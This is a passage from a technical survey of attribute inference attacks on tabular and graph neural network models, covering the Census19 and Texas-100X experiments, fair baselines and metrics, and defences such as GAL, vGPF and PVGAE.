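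Jayaraman and Evans's Census19 dataset covers about 1.7 million people in the United States, with 12 attributes such as age, education and occupation. Its target model predicts whether someone earns more than $90,000. Texas-100X has records of 925,128 hospital patients, with 10 attributes, and its target model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The researchers trained each target model, a small neural network, on 50,000 records. For imputation, they trained a separate network to predict the sensitive attribute from the others, without access to the target model. The table shows how often each method was right.

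| Method | Gender, Census19 | Race, Census19 | Gender, Texas-100X | Ethnicity, Texas-100X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Membership-test rule | 57% | 65% | 57% | 58% |
| Model's confidence in the true label | 63% | 6% | 62% | 64% |
| Three-case rule | 63% | 6% | 59% | 60% |
| Weighted rule | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

Except for gender on Census19, guessing the most common value did at least as well as every attack that leaves out imputation. Choosing whichever of the seven race values made the model most confident was right only 6% of the time, probably because this rule ignores how rare most of those values are. The weighted rule, which includes imputation, beat guessing the most common value in every column, but it beat imputation by only 1 to 5 points. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that these attacks succeed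 mainly because of imputation.

The five-point gain for gender on Census19 is much larger than the variation between runs, but the attack may have gained from knowing each person's income bracket rather than from the model, as happened when Mehnaz and colleagues inferred marital status. The attacks use the label, which here is income and is related to gender. Imputation, as Jayaraman and Evans define it, uses a person's other attributes but not the label.

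### Finding the people with a rare value

Average accuracy can hide an adversary who confidently identifies a few people with a rare attribute value, which Jayaraman and Evans consider the greater danger. They therefore ranked 10,000 people from the training set by how likely each was to be Hispanic and measured top-k precision with $k = 100$, the fraction of the 100 highest-ranked people who were Hispanic. About 28% of the patients in Texas-100X are Hispanic, so picking people at random would give a precision of about 0.28.

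They also introduced a white-box attack that uses the activations of a network's neurons, the numbers that its internal units produce for a given record:

1. Take the records of people whose ethnicity the adversary knows, and set the ethnicity to "Hispanic" in all of them, including those where it is false.
2. Run the model on these records and note each neuron's activation.
3. Find the ten neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with people's true ethnicity.
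4. Run the model on each target's record, again with the ethnicity set to "Hispanic", and average the activations of those ten neurons, giving more weight to the stronger correlations. A high average suggests that the target is Hispanic.

Because every record has the same ethnicity after step 1, any difference in activation comes from the other attributes. The attack therefore finds neurons that are more active when the rest of a record looks like a Hispanic patient's. The strongest correlation for a single neuron was 0.39.

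The next table gives the precision for the top 100 people. Both attacks use a small decision tree to combine information from the model with imputation.

| Records the adversary knows | Imputation | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

With 5,000 known records, the differences are within the margin of error. With 50, imputation does slightly worse than picking people at random, while the white-box attack is still right about half the time. A model therefore helps an adversary most when they have few known records. Fifty records are too few to learn how ethnicity relates to age, diagnosis and hospital charges, but the target model learned something about this from 50,000 patients, and 50 records are enough to find the neurons that reflect it.

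But the adversary needs access to the right part of the model. The model's confidence alone gave a precision of 0.28, the same as random selection, no matter how many records the adversary knew.

An adversary may also have plenty of data from the wrong population. When the 5,000 known records came from the 266 hospitals with the fewest patients, where only about a fifth of patients are Hispanic, imputation's precision fell to 0.44. Multiplying its probabilities by the white-box scores raised precision to 0.52.

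Some of the white-box attack's advantage may reflect poor imputation. When the aim was to find Asian people in Census19, imputation had a precision of 0.55 with 50 known records, 0.25 with 500 and 0.91 with 5,000. Ten times as much data from the same population should not halve the precision, so the imputation network probably trained badly on the 500 records. The white-box attack had a precision of 0.85 with 500 records, and its lead would probably shrink against a simpler imputation method that works better with few examples.

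To test for memorisation, Jayaraman and Evans identified the Hispanic patients whom the white-box attack had flagged but imputation had missed, an average of 39 per run. They removed these patients from the training data and retrained the model. About 23 remained exposed, and 11 others became exposed. Most of the exposure therefore came from general patterns rather than the patients' own records. The rest may have been cases of memorisation, but retraining on unchanged data might also have moved some people across the cut-off, and the study did not test this.

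### Whether a population pattern can violate privacy

The warfarin attack described earlier looks like a serious leak or none, depending on the comparison. Its 22-point gain was measured against guessing from how common each variant is. In *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, Francis and Wagner (2025) argue that the proper comparison is the same attack on patients outside the training data, which they calculate reduces the gain to 3 points.

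Francis and Wagner conclude that the warfarin researchers were wrong about the risk, because a dataset cannot violate the privacy of people who are not in it and who are independent of those who are. If an attack works equally well on outsiders, it reveals only a general pattern. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes a related objection to comparing what an adversary knows before and after a data release. Such a comparison would count every general finding as a privacy violation, including the link between smoking and cancer. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a group of experts on differential privacy and cryptography took the same side in a dispute over the 2020 US census.

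Han and Wang take the opposite view in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, arguing that accurate inference from other people's records can disclose an individual's private information. Jayaraman and Evans agree that a model adds no risk if it reveals only a pattern that the adversary already knows. But the pattern is often not public, and the model can then help an adversary harm someone. It makes no difference to that person whether the adversary used their record or a pattern, and withholding their data would not have prevented the harm.

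Both sides could accept the same measurements and still disagree about which of them count as a privacy loss. Either way, the measurements help the model's owner choose a remedy. Removing people's records or training with differential privacy addresses what the model learned from individuals, but an attacker can still use a general pattern unless the owner limits access to the model or changes what it encodes.

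The argument that the model reveals only general knowledge is weaker for graphs. Francis and Wagner's principle covers people who are independent of those in the dataset, but U is not independent of U's friends. In the neighbour-value case, the model reveals an average over four particular friends, so changing one friend's value changes it. By contrast, a finding about smoking draws on thousands of patients, and no single record visibly affects it.

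### A fair comparison

To find out what a particular graph model adds, a tester can make four attempts on the same targets, each with one more source of information:

1. Guess the most common value for everyone.
2. Impute from features. Train a classifier on the people whose sensitive attribute the adversary knows, using their other attributes and, if the adversary knows it, the label that the model predicts.
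3. Impute with the graph. Add the friends' features and known sensitive values, for example through feature propagation or a GNN that the adversary trains.
4. Attack the model, using its outputs together with everything from step 3.

Any improvement in step 2 comes from people's profiles, and any further improvement in step 3 comes from their friendships. Only the difference between steps 3 and 4 can be attributed to the model, and only if both steps use the same known people and are tuned equally carefully. One way to keep the comparison fair is to use the same type of classifier in both steps and add the model's outputs as extra inputs in step 4. If the service lets customers submit their own records, those outputs should include the model's responses to each possible value of the attribute.

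Researchers disagree about how much knowledge to give the adversary. Francis and Wagner want the strongest possible baseline, which may use any prediction method and all of the original data except the target's record. They do not intend it to represent a real attacker. Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, object that an outsider could never obtain data that match the private training set so closely. In their tests on Adult, an older set of census records, imputation beat the query attacks only when the people whose records the adversary had included roughly the same proportion of married people as the training data.

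Francis and Wagner's baseline is suited to testing whether the release exposes something specific to U's record, while a baseline with realistic knowledge shows how much a particular adversary, such as the contractor, would gain from the model. Since that gain depends heavily on what the adversary already knows, the tester should repeat the comparison with several levels of prior knowledge, as Jayaraman and Evans did.

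The targets should include people inside and outside the training data. If the attack does better on those inside and imputation does not, the model has probably memorised something. With graphs, leaving a person out of training usually means removing their links as well, which changes their friends' embeddings. A cleaner test is to blank only the sensitive values of a random half of the targets before training, keeping their links and other features. Apart from chance, any difference between the two halves must then come from training on the true values.

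### One extra correct answer in 100

Suppose a tester tries this on 100 people. Guessing the most common value is right for 70 of them, imputation with the graph for 78, and the attack for 79. The attack is right for only one more person than imputation, which is too small a difference to show that the model leaks even a little.

An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ people has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.79 \times 0.21}{100}} \approx 0.041$$

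or about 4 points. The attack's true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 71% to 87%, so the extra point shows nothing. If the tester had measured imputation and the attack on separate groups of 100 people, the standard error of the difference would be larger still, at 5.8 points.

Testing both methods on the same people, known as pairing, removes some of this noise. Some people are easy for both methods and others are hard for both, and neither kind says anything about which method is better. Only the people on whom the methods disagree matter. Suppose the attack is right and imputation wrong for 8 people, and the reverse is true for 7. With $b = 8$ and $c = 7$, the standard error of the difference is

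$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b + c) - \frac{(b - c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.039$$

The result is still about as informative as getting 8 heads in 15 coin tosses. With 10,000 targets and the same proportions, the counts would be 800 and 700, and the standard error would fall to about 0.4 points, so a one-point gain would be fairly strong evidence that the attack is better. The tester needs about 6,000 people with pairing, or about 13,500 in each group without it, for the gain to reach twice its standard error.

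With only 100 people, even imputation's eight-point gain over guessing is uncertain. If imputation corrects 14 wrong guesses and replaces 6 right ones with wrong answers, the standard error of the gain is 4.4 points, so the gain is less than twice its standard error.

A thorough test needs many targets and several trained models. Olatunji and colleagues reused the same 100 nodes in all ten runs, so their averages still depend on which nodes they happened to pick. Repeated runs do help average out differences between trained models, since two models trained on the same data can leak different amounts.

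The formulas above assume that people's results are independent, but an attack that is wrong about one person may also be wrong about their friends. If so, 100 people from a few circles of friends provide much less information than 100 strangers. The tester can spread the targets across the network, or estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole communities instead of individuals.

### How each metric can mislead

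Precision is the share of people an attack labels with a value who have it, and recall is the share of people with the value whom the attack labels correctly. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, can be high even for an attack that uses no information about individuals, as on the German dataset of bank clients that Song and Palanisamy used to test Taipan. For this dataset, the table compares two attacks that use GCNs with random guessing in proportion to how common each value is, when the auxiliary and target data are halves of the same network.

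| Method | Average AUC | Average F1 | Attributes wrong | People with every attribute right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing by frequency | 0.54 | 0.60 | 36% | 26% |
| Separate models | 0.67 | 0.43 | 33% | 14% |
| Taipan | 0.70 | 0.76 | 21% | 57% |

Guessing easily beats the separate models on F1, although it uses no information about individual clients. If a share $p$ of people have a value and the adversary guesses it at random for the same share, precision, recall and F1 all come to about $p$. In the most uneven attribute in German, 79% of clients have the common value. Guessing therefore gets an F1 of about 0.79 if the common value counts as positive and about 0.21 if the rare one does. Guessing the common value for everyone would raise the first score to 0.88. An F1 score is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which value they counted as positive and what guessing would score.

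This kind of guessing does not raise AUC. The 0.54 in the table probably differs from 0.5 only by chance, since the test covers about 100 clients. But a high AUC can exaggerate the danger when a value is rare. Suppose 1% of users have a certain diagnosis, and an attack flags 80% of them along with 10% of everyone else. Its AUC is about 0.85. Among 10,000 users, it flags 80 people with the diagnosis and 990 without it, so more than nine in ten of the people it flags do not have the diagnosis.

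Top-k precision directly measures how far the adversary can trust its most confident inferences, but it ignores the other candidates. Jayaraman and Evans's 10,000 candidates included about 2,800 Hispanic patients, so even an adversary with a perfect score on the top 100 would find fewer than 4% of them. The score also depends on $k$, which the tester should fix before seeing the results.

Average accuracy has the opposite problem, because it can hide a small number of near-certain inferences. Francis and Wagner cite an attempt to identify people in a set of Netflix ratings, which produced a very confident match for only 2 of 50 targets. In the US Census Bureau's revised analysis of an attack on its own 2010 data, the attacker could infer race or ethnicity with 95% precision for just 0.3% of the population, but that is nearly a million people. Francis and Wagner therefore recommend measuring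 precision and recall at a range of confidence cut-offs, for both the attack and the baseline. When they did this with anonymised tables, more than a quarter of the attacks went from being classified as safe under the earlier approach to being classified as a risk.

For attacks on several attributes at once, Song and Palanisamy also report the share of attributes that the attack gets wrong. This measure, too, needs a strong baseline. On their Credit dataset, guessing values in proportion to their frequency gets 33% of the attributes wrong, while Taipan gets 22% to 26% wrong, depending on the type of GNN. But about 91% of people have the most common value for one attribute, and 55% do for the other. Always guessing the most common value would therefore get only about 27% wrong, so Taipan's lead over this baseline is much smaller.

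The share of people for whom an attack infers every attribute correctly is a stricter measure, and a low figure can make the risk look smaller than it is. If an attack infers each attribute with 80% accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets every attribute right for 51% of people when there are three attributes and 11% when there are ten, even though each attribute is equally exposed in both cases. On German, the separate models got everything right for only 14% of clients, but they got two-thirds of the attributes right. If one attribute is a diagnosis and the others are gender and age group, the result for the diagnosis matters more than any average.

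### Groups that are easier to attack

An attack that adds one point on average might add nothing for most people and a lot for a few. Kabir and colleagues studied whether an adversary can find the most exposed groups without knowing anyone's true value. They expected query attacks to work best in groups where the sensitive attribute correlates strongly with the label. For example, if nearly all high earners in one occupation are married and nearly all low earners are single, a model that predicts income can reveal a lot about marital status in that occupation.

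Their method compares the model's confidence across groups:

1. Submit each person's record once with "married" and once with "single", and keep the people for whom the model predicts the true income bracket both times.
2. In each group, plot the confidence for "married" against the confidence for "single". Fit one line through the points for high earners and another through the points for low earners.
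3. Measure the angle between the two lines. A wide angle suggests a strong correlation, so attack the groups with the widest angles.

On Census19, Kabir and colleagues chose the training records so that the correlation differed among 51 groups, one for each state and the District of Columbia. The ranking by angle closely matched the ranking by attack success, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. On Texas-100X, the ranking was almost exactly reversed, with a rank correlation of about −0.9. Kabir and colleagues count this as informative too, but an adversary who doesn't know the true values couldn't tell that the ranking needs reversing.

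Both experiments show that correlation affects exposure, but they cannot show how much groups differ in practice, because the researchers set the differences themselves. Their test on the unaltered Adult data is better evidence of that. The table shows how often each method correctly inferred marital status in that test. "Matching" means that the adversary's data had the same distribution as the training data.

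| People attacked | Three-case rule | Label-only attack | Imputation, matching data | Imputation, mismatched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70.0% | 70.6% | 74.5% | 65.1% |
| A quarter, chosen by occupation | 74.8% | 74.9% | 79.8% | 63.9% |
| A tenth, chosen by occupation | 81.6% | 81.7% | 81.5% | 65.2% |
| A tenth, chosen by four attributes | 86.7% | 86.8% | 77.9% | 68.7% |

An adversary who can choose targets can do much better than the average result, but it is less clear whether the model is the reason. When the adversary chose targets by occupation, imputation with matching data did as well as the attacks or better. The attacks did about nine points better than imputation when the adversary chose by occupation, type of employer, race and sex together. But the adversary chose targets separately for each method, so the last row compares results for different people.

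The table also lacks the simplest baseline, which is to guess the most common value within the chosen group. Married and single people are almost equally common across the whole dataset, but a group such as white men in well-paid occupations might be mostly married. Guessing "married" for everyone in that group would then be highly accurate without querying the model. A tester who reports results by group has to recalculate every baseline for each group, or groups where one value is much more common will wrongly appear vulnerable to the attack.

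Kabir and colleagues also tried to even out the exposure by dropping training records until the correlation was the same in every group. On Census19, this reduced the gap in attack accuracy between men and women from 12.5 to 2.1 points. The model trained on only two-thirds of the data, and its own accuracy changed little.

For a graph model, the groups should reflect network position as well as demographics, because Taipan did best on well-connected people and those who resemble their friends. The tester should also report results separately for each value of the sensitive attribute, because an attack can do well on average while missing nearly everyone with a rare value.

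However, when a tester compares many groups, some can look more exposed than they are by chance. If an attack's true accuracy is 78% in each of 50 groups of 100 people, the highest measured accuracy will be about 87%. To avoid this error, the tester can use half of the people to find the groups that seem most exposed and the other half to measure how exposed those groups are.

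## Training representations that hide the attribute

A platform that has to release embeddings can train its model against a simulated attacker. The attacker is trained to predict the sensitive attribute from the embeddings, while the model is trained to do its usual task and make the attacker fail. The contractor would still receive a row of numbers for U, but ideally those numbers would not reveal whether U's value is 1 or 0.

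Training has to remove more than a user's sensitive attribute itself, because their friends' values for that attribute and any tastes or habits that correlate with it also predict it.

### GAL: an encoder against a simulated attacker

Liao and colleagues built a defence of this kind for graphs and named it GAL, short for Graph AdversariaL Networks. It has three parts. The encoder $g$ is a GNN that turns the graph data $X$ into embeddings $Z$. The decoder $h$ predicts the task label $Y$ from the embeddings, and the attacker $f$ predicts the sensitive attribute $A$ from them. Training looks for a solution to

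$$\min_{g,\,h}\ \max_{f}\ \ \varepsilon_Y\big(h(Z)\big) - \lambda\,\varepsilon_A\big(f(Z)\big), \qquad Z = g(X)$$

where $\varepsilon_Y$ and $\varepsilon_A$ are the errors in predicting the label and the attribute. The attacker's only influence is on $\varepsilon_A$, which it makes as small as it can. The encoder has to keep $\varepsilon_Y$ small and $\varepsilon_A$ large at the same time. The number $\lambda$ sets how much hiding matters, and at 0 the model trains as usual.

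Training repeats a short loop:

1. Compute the embeddings of a batch of nodes.
2. On ordinary steps, adjust the encoder and decoder to predict the task label better.
3. On every $n$th step, adjust the attacker to predict the attribute better, and adjust the encoder to make the attribute harder to predict.

Step 3 trains the encoder and the attacker toward opposite goals, and gradient reversal can train both with one calculation. A reversal layer between them passes the embeddings forward unchanged but flips the sign of the training signal that comes back from the attacker. If raising one coordinate of U's embedding would increase the attacker's error, ordinary training would lower that coordinate, but the flipped signal raises it.

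The published procedure differs slightly from the formula. It applies $\lambda$ by scaling the learning rate of the adversarial step, and that rate applies to both the encoder and the simulated attacker. A small $\lambda$ therefore also makes the simulated attacker learn slowly.

### Two ways to measure the gap between groups

The more the embeddings of people with value 1 differ from those of people with value 0, the better an attacker can infer the attribute. Liao and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as the largest gap any attacker can achieve between the share of people with value 1 that it labels 1 and the share of people with value 0 that it labels 1. If the best attacker labels 60% of the first group and 40% of the second group as 1, the advantage is 0.2. When every possible attacker is allowed, the advantage equals the total variation distance between the distributions of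 the two groups' embeddings.

Total variation distance is a poor objective for gradual training. If everyone with attribute value 0 has the embedding 0 and everyone with value 1 has the embedding 0.01, an attacker can separate the two groups perfectly. The total variation distance is therefore 1, the same as if the second group's embedding were 100. Moving the groups closer together doesn't reduce this distance until they coincide, when it drops to 0.

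The alternative is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one group's embeddings would have to move to match the other's. In the example it is 0.01, and it shrinks steadily as the groups get closer. In this version of GAL, the attacker gives each embedding a score instead of a class, and two embeddings' scores may differ by no more than the distance between the embeddings. Training penalises the difference between the two groups' average scores. On the Cora citation network, this version made performance on the main task more stable.

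In the same example, an attacker whose scores must change slowly can barely distinguish groups 0.01 apart, but a new attacker without that limit can separate them completely.

### Results on MovieLens and elsewhere

The main test again used the MovieLens-1M recommender, with gender as the attribute to hide. The table gives the results for $\lambda = 0.5$. Rating error is the root-mean-square error in stars.

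| GNN and version of GAL | Attacker's AUC, undefended | Attacker's AUC, with GAL | Rating error, undefended | Rating error, with GAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChebNet, total variation | 0.707 | 0.642 | 0.852 | 0.881 |
| ChebNet, Wasserstein | 0.707 | 0.605 | 0.852 | 0.872 |
| GraphSAGE, total variation | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.849 | 0.866 |
| GraphSAGE, Wasserstein | 0.734 | 0.715 | 0.849 | 0.893 |

With ChebNet and the Wasserstein version, the defence removed about half of the attacker's advantage over guessing. It also raised the rating error by 0.02 stars. Always predicting the dataset's average rating gives an error of about 1.12 stars, and the undefended model improves on this by 0.27, so the defence cancelled about 8% of that improvement.

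GraphSAGE with the Wasserstein version had the largest increase in rating error and barely hid gender. A stricter setting lowered the attacker's AUC to 0.516, close to guessing, but raised the rating error to 0.970, so the model lost nearly half of its improvement over predicting the average rating. When the same setup hid occupation, the rating error reached 1.117, which was no better than having no recommender.

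A model can become useless for its task and still reveal the attribute. On the citation network CiteSeer, the task was to predict links and the attribute was a paper's subject. In the strictest setting with a GCN and total variation, link prediction had an AUC of 0.500, no better than guessing, while the attacker still had a macro F1 of 0.652. On a network of English words, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.5 worsened both task performance and protection. Liao and colleagues report that training on MovieLens also becomes unstable when $\lambda$ exceeds 10.

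GAL can also defend against an adversary who infers U's attribute from a neighbour's embedding. During training, a random walk along the links picks a nearby node, and the simulated attacker has to predict U's value from that node's embedding. At low values of $\lambda$, this training protected neighbours' embeddings more than users' own, so an owner who fears both attacks should train against both.

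### What hiding costs the task

If the attribute is related to the task label, a model that hides the attribute has to make some mistakes on the task. Liao and colleagues prove how many, for a yes/no attribute and a yes/no label. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two groups in the share of people with label 1, and let $W$ be the Wasserstein distance between the groups' embeddings. Then

$$\varepsilon_{Y \mid A=0} + \varepsilon_{Y \mid A=1} \ \ge\ \delta - C\,W \ \ge\ \delta - 2RC\cdot \text{Adv}$$

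In words, the task errors in the two groups add up to at least the difference between their label rates, minus an allowance for whatever the embeddings still reveal. The theorem assumes that the decoder's output changes by at most $C$ for each unit of distance between embeddings, and that all embeddings lie within a distance $R$ of the origin. $\text{Adv}$ is the advantage of the best possible attacker. If a share $\alpha$ of people have the value 0, the overall error satisfies

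$$\varepsilon_Y \ \ge\ \min(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha)\,\big(\delta - C\,W\big)$$

Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of another group of the same size cancel their subscriptions, so $\delta = 0.4$. If the embeddings hide the group completely, $W = 0$ and the error is at least $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, because a model that uses them must predict "cancels" for the same share $q$ of each group. It is then wrong for at least $|0.7 - q|$ of the first group and $|q - 0.3|$ of the second. These add up to at least 0.4 for any $q$, so the average error is at least 0.2.

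The minimum overall error is much lower when one group is a small minority. If that group makes up 10% of users, the minimum is only 0.04. But the two groups' error rates still have to add up to 0.4, so a model could reach this minimum by being right about everyone in the majority and wrong about 40% of the minority. An owner who checks only overall accuracy would not notice that the errors all fall on the minority.

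The theorem gives a lower bound on error and does not predict how much accuracy a model will lose. A model that was already wrong about 25% of people might hide the attribute without becoming less accurate. If the label rates are equal, the lower bound is zero.

### What the guarantee against attackers is worth

A second theorem limits the attacker. It uses conditional entropy, $H^* = H(A \mid Z)$, the uncertainty about the attribute that remains after someone sees the embedding. For a yes/no attribute it runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (a coin toss). Any attacker who sees only the embeddings is wrong with probability

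$$\Pr\big(f(Z) \ne A\big) \ \ge\ \frac{H^*}{2\log_2(6/H^*)}$$

and an attacker whose output changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance is wrong with probability at least $\min(\alpha, 1-\alpha)(1 - C\,W^*)$, where $W^*$ is the Wasserstein distance at the solution.

The first bound is loose. If two equal groups have identical embeddings, every attacker is wrong half of the time, but the bound guarantees an error rate of only 19%. The second bound gives the correct 50% in that case, but it does not apply to attackers whose output changes sharply, such as the one who separated 0 from 0.01.

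Liao and colleagues also assume that the decoder and attacker can represent any function, that training uses the whole population instead of a sample, and that training reaches the solution of the game. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice. The most serious difficulty is that nobody knows $H^*$. The owner can measure the simulated attacker's error, which in theory is never below $H^*$ but may be far above it. A weak attacker therefore makes the embeddings look safer than they are, and putting its error into the formula would give an invalid guarantee.

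### Limiting information without an opponent

The mutual information $I(A;Z)$ is the number of bits that the embedding $Z$ reveals about the attribute $A$. With an unlimited attacker, GAL's game is equivalent to keeping $I(Y;Z)$ high and $I(A;Z)$ low. Lin, Lan and Cao's *Graph Privacy Funnel* pursues a similar aim without training an opponent, and attributes GAL's uneven results to the instability of such training.

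They start from a constrained problem. The embedding should carry as little as possible about the attribute, and as little as possible about anything else that the task does not need, while keeping enough information about the label beyond what the attribute reveals:

$$\min\ I(A;Z) + I(X;Z \mid A, Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(Y;Z \mid A) \ge \text{a threshold}$$

Because the encoder sees the attribute and the label only through the graph data $X$, the total information in the embedding splits into three parts:

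$$I(X;Z) = I(A;Z) + I(Y;Z \mid A) + I(X;Z \mid A, Y)$$

The two quantities to minimise are therefore $I(X;Z) - I(Y;Z \mid A)$. Adding the constraint with a weight turns the whole problem into minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z \mid A)$$

with $\beta$ equal to that weight plus 1. Neither term is practical to compute exactly, so the method, called vGPF, minimises an upper bound:

$$\mathcal{L} \ \le\ D_{KL}\big(P(Z \mid X)\,\|\,Q(Z)\big) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(Y \mid Z, A)}{Q(Y \mid A)}\right]$$

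The encoder gives each node a mean and a spread for every coordinate, then draws the embedding at random from the resulting distributions. The first term measures how far these distributions are from $Q(Z)$, a distribution shared by all nodes. The second term rewards good predictions from a decoder that receives the embedding and the true attribute. Because the decoder already receives a user's gender, storing gender in the embedding adds to the first term without improving the second, so training favors embeddings that hide it.

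The printed proof of the bound on the second term contains a sign error. The bound still holds if $Q(Y \mid A)$ is the true distribution of labels. The method does not need to compute that distribution, because it has no effect on training.

Lin and colleagues tested vGPF on MovieLens-1M, three citation networks and two knowledge graphs, which link words or entities by their relations. They trained the attackers on the finished embeddings. The table shows their MovieLens results, including those for GAL and CFC, an earlier fairness method. Each rating error is for a model trained to hide the attribute in the preceding column.

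| Method | Gender, attacker's AUC | Rating error | Age, attacker's macro F1 | Rating error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.753 | 0.870 | 0.192 | 0.870 |
| CFC | 0.524 | 0.927 | 0.112 | 0.988 |
| GAL, total variation | 0.585 | 0.928 | 0.110 | 0.876 |
| GAL, Wasserstein | 0.501 | 0.981 | 0.095 | 1.213 |
| vGPF | 0.499 | 0.905 | 0.086 | 0.871 |

vGPF reduced the gender attack to guessing at a lower cost than the other methods. The age scores need a baseline. Naming the most common of the seven age bands for everyone would score about 0.07, so by this measure vGPF left the attacker little. The comparison with GAL is less persuasive. An error of 1.213 is worse than predicting the average rating, whereas Liao and colleagues themselves reported 0.888 for hiding age with the Wasserstein version and ChebNet. The GAL model in the comparison had probably failed to train properly.

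A bigger problem is that vGPF's decoder, which predicts the ratings, receives the user's true gender, according to its diagrams. If the reported errors come from that decoder, some of its accuracy comes from information that GAL's decoder never gets. The trade-off theorem covers only predictors that work from the embeddings alone, so its lower bound does not apply to this one. A platform that makes its own predictions can also use gender if it already holds it, but sending gender to a contractor along with the embeddings would defeat the purpose of hiding it.

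The other datasets gave mixed results. On Cora with a GCN, the strongest setting cut the attacker's macro F1 from 0.763 to 0.348, but the AUC for link prediction fell only from 0.921 to 0.885. On the network of English words, the attacker's score for parts of speech fell only from 0.754 to 0.693, while the link-prediction score fell from 0.462 to 0.133. In the formula, a larger $\beta$ favours the task, but in the reported results a larger value means more hiding, and 0 means no protection.

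A direct estimate of the mutual information on Cora is harder to reconcile with the attack scores. As the protection increased, the estimated information about a paper's subject fell but stayed between roughly 2.2 and 2.6. Cora's seven subject labels carry about 2.6 bits in total, so if the estimates are in bits, the embeddings still held roughly four-fifths or more of that information when the attacker was doing poorly. If the estimates are in nats, they exceed the possible maximum of about 1.8, and the estimator was wrong. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers no rigorous guarantee of the kind differential privacy provides.

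### When only some users disclose the attribute

GAL and vGPF both require the attribute of every user they are trained on, and U has withheld it. The platform could train on the users who disclosed theirs and hope that the protection extends to the rest. But people who hide an attribute may differ from those who publish it, and in a network, one group's disclosures also reveal information about the other. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a platform where men publish their ages and women do not. Because friends tend to be of similar age, the men's ages reveal the women's.

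Zhao, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Unveiling the Role of Message Passing in Dual-Privacy Preservation on GNNs*, worked out when message passing makes this worse. In their model, each person's features are random numbers whose average depends on the person's group. They measure leakage as a statistical distance between the two groups' embeddings. Let everyone have $d$ friends, and let $B$ be the share of friends in the same group minus the share in the other group. From the means and variances that they derive, one round of message passing multiplies the leakage by

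$$\frac{(1 + dB)^2}{1 + d}$$

With four friends, 70% of them in the same group, $B$ is 0.4 and leakage grows by 35%. With 16 friends and the same 70% share, it more than triples. If friendships don't depend on the attribute, $B$ is 0 and leakage with four friends falls to a fifth of its original level, because averaging in friends whose attributes are unrelated to a person's blurs what that person's own features reveal. Message passing therefore increases leakage only when $B$ exceeds a threshold, which is about 0.31 with four friends. The published formula has an extra factor of $d$, which puts the threshold at only 0.03 and makes amplification look almost unavoidable. Zhao and colleagues' defence combines adversarial training with correcting biased links.

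*Learning Privacy-Preserving Graph Convolutional Network with Partially Observed Sensitive Attributes* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) proposed DP-GCN, a method for cases where only some users disclose the sensitive attribute. Despite its name, DP-GCN does not rely on differential privacy. One module splits the information in users' non-sensitive features into two orthogonal representations, one that predicts the sensitive attribute and one that does not. A second module trains a GCN on the non-sensitive representation alone. According to Zhang and colleagues, separating out the attribute for users who disclosed it also helped protect those who had not.

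Hu and Song (2023), in *Independent Distribution Regularization for Private Graph Embedding*, object that orthogonal representations can still depend on each other. A simple case shows why. Draw a number at random from −1, 0 and 1. It has zero correlation with its own square, yet anyone who knows the number knows the square. Their alternative, PVGAE, also trains a sensitive and a non-sensitive encoder, but penalises dependence between the two outputs. If two standard normal quantities have correlation $\rho$, their sum divided by $\sqrt{2}$ has variance $1 + \rho$. Pushing that sum towards a standard normal distribution therefore pushes $\rho$ to 0. For quantities that are jointly normal,

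$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - \rho^2)$$

so zero correlation does mean zero mutual information. But real embeddings need not be jointly normal, and the number and its square would slip past this penalty too.

Hu and Song compared the methods on Facebook networks from two American universities and on the Credit dataset. The table shows how often a newly trained neural network inferred the sensitive attribute when the defences had been trained with everyone's values of that attribute. The last column gives the AUC for predicting links at Yale.

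| Method | Class year, Yale | Gender, Rochester | Marital status, Credit | Links, Yale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.8% | 69.0% | 66.6% | 0.893 |
| GAE-MI (mutual information, with an opponent) | 75.2% | 65.9% | 68.3% | 0.831 |
| VFAE (independence penalty) | 68.7% | 58.2% | 62.2% | 0.827 |
| DP-GCN | 68.6% | 59.2% | 63.4% | 0.817 |
| PVGAE | 66.5% | 56.6% | 62.3% | 0.841 |

PVGAE did best or nearly best, although a penalty borrowed from fairness research came close. No method hid class year or marital status completely. A little over half of the people in Credit are single, so an attacker who is right 62% of the time still does better than one who guesses "single" for everyone. It is also hard to tell from Credit how much hiding marital status hurts prediction, because PVGAE's accuracy in predicting defaults (78.4%) is about what one gets by predicting that nobody defaults.

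When the defences had the attribute for only 10% of users, attack accuracy at Yale rose to 73.1% for DP-GCN and only slightly for PVGAE. Hu and Song found that when half of the users disclosed the attribute, attackers did better on those who had not. They suggest that sharing it with the platform protects users better, but the gaps were 1.2 points at Yale, 0.1 at Rochester and 0.8 on Credit, all small enough to be due to chance.

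To hide the attribute that users in U withheld, these methods train a model that can infer it. PVGAE's sensitive encoder learns to predict the attribute from the users who disclosed it, and can then be applied to U. *Counterfactual Fairness for Graph Neural Networks*, a fairness method for the same situation, explicitly trains an estimator to fill in the missing values. The platform should restrict access to such a model or delete it after training.

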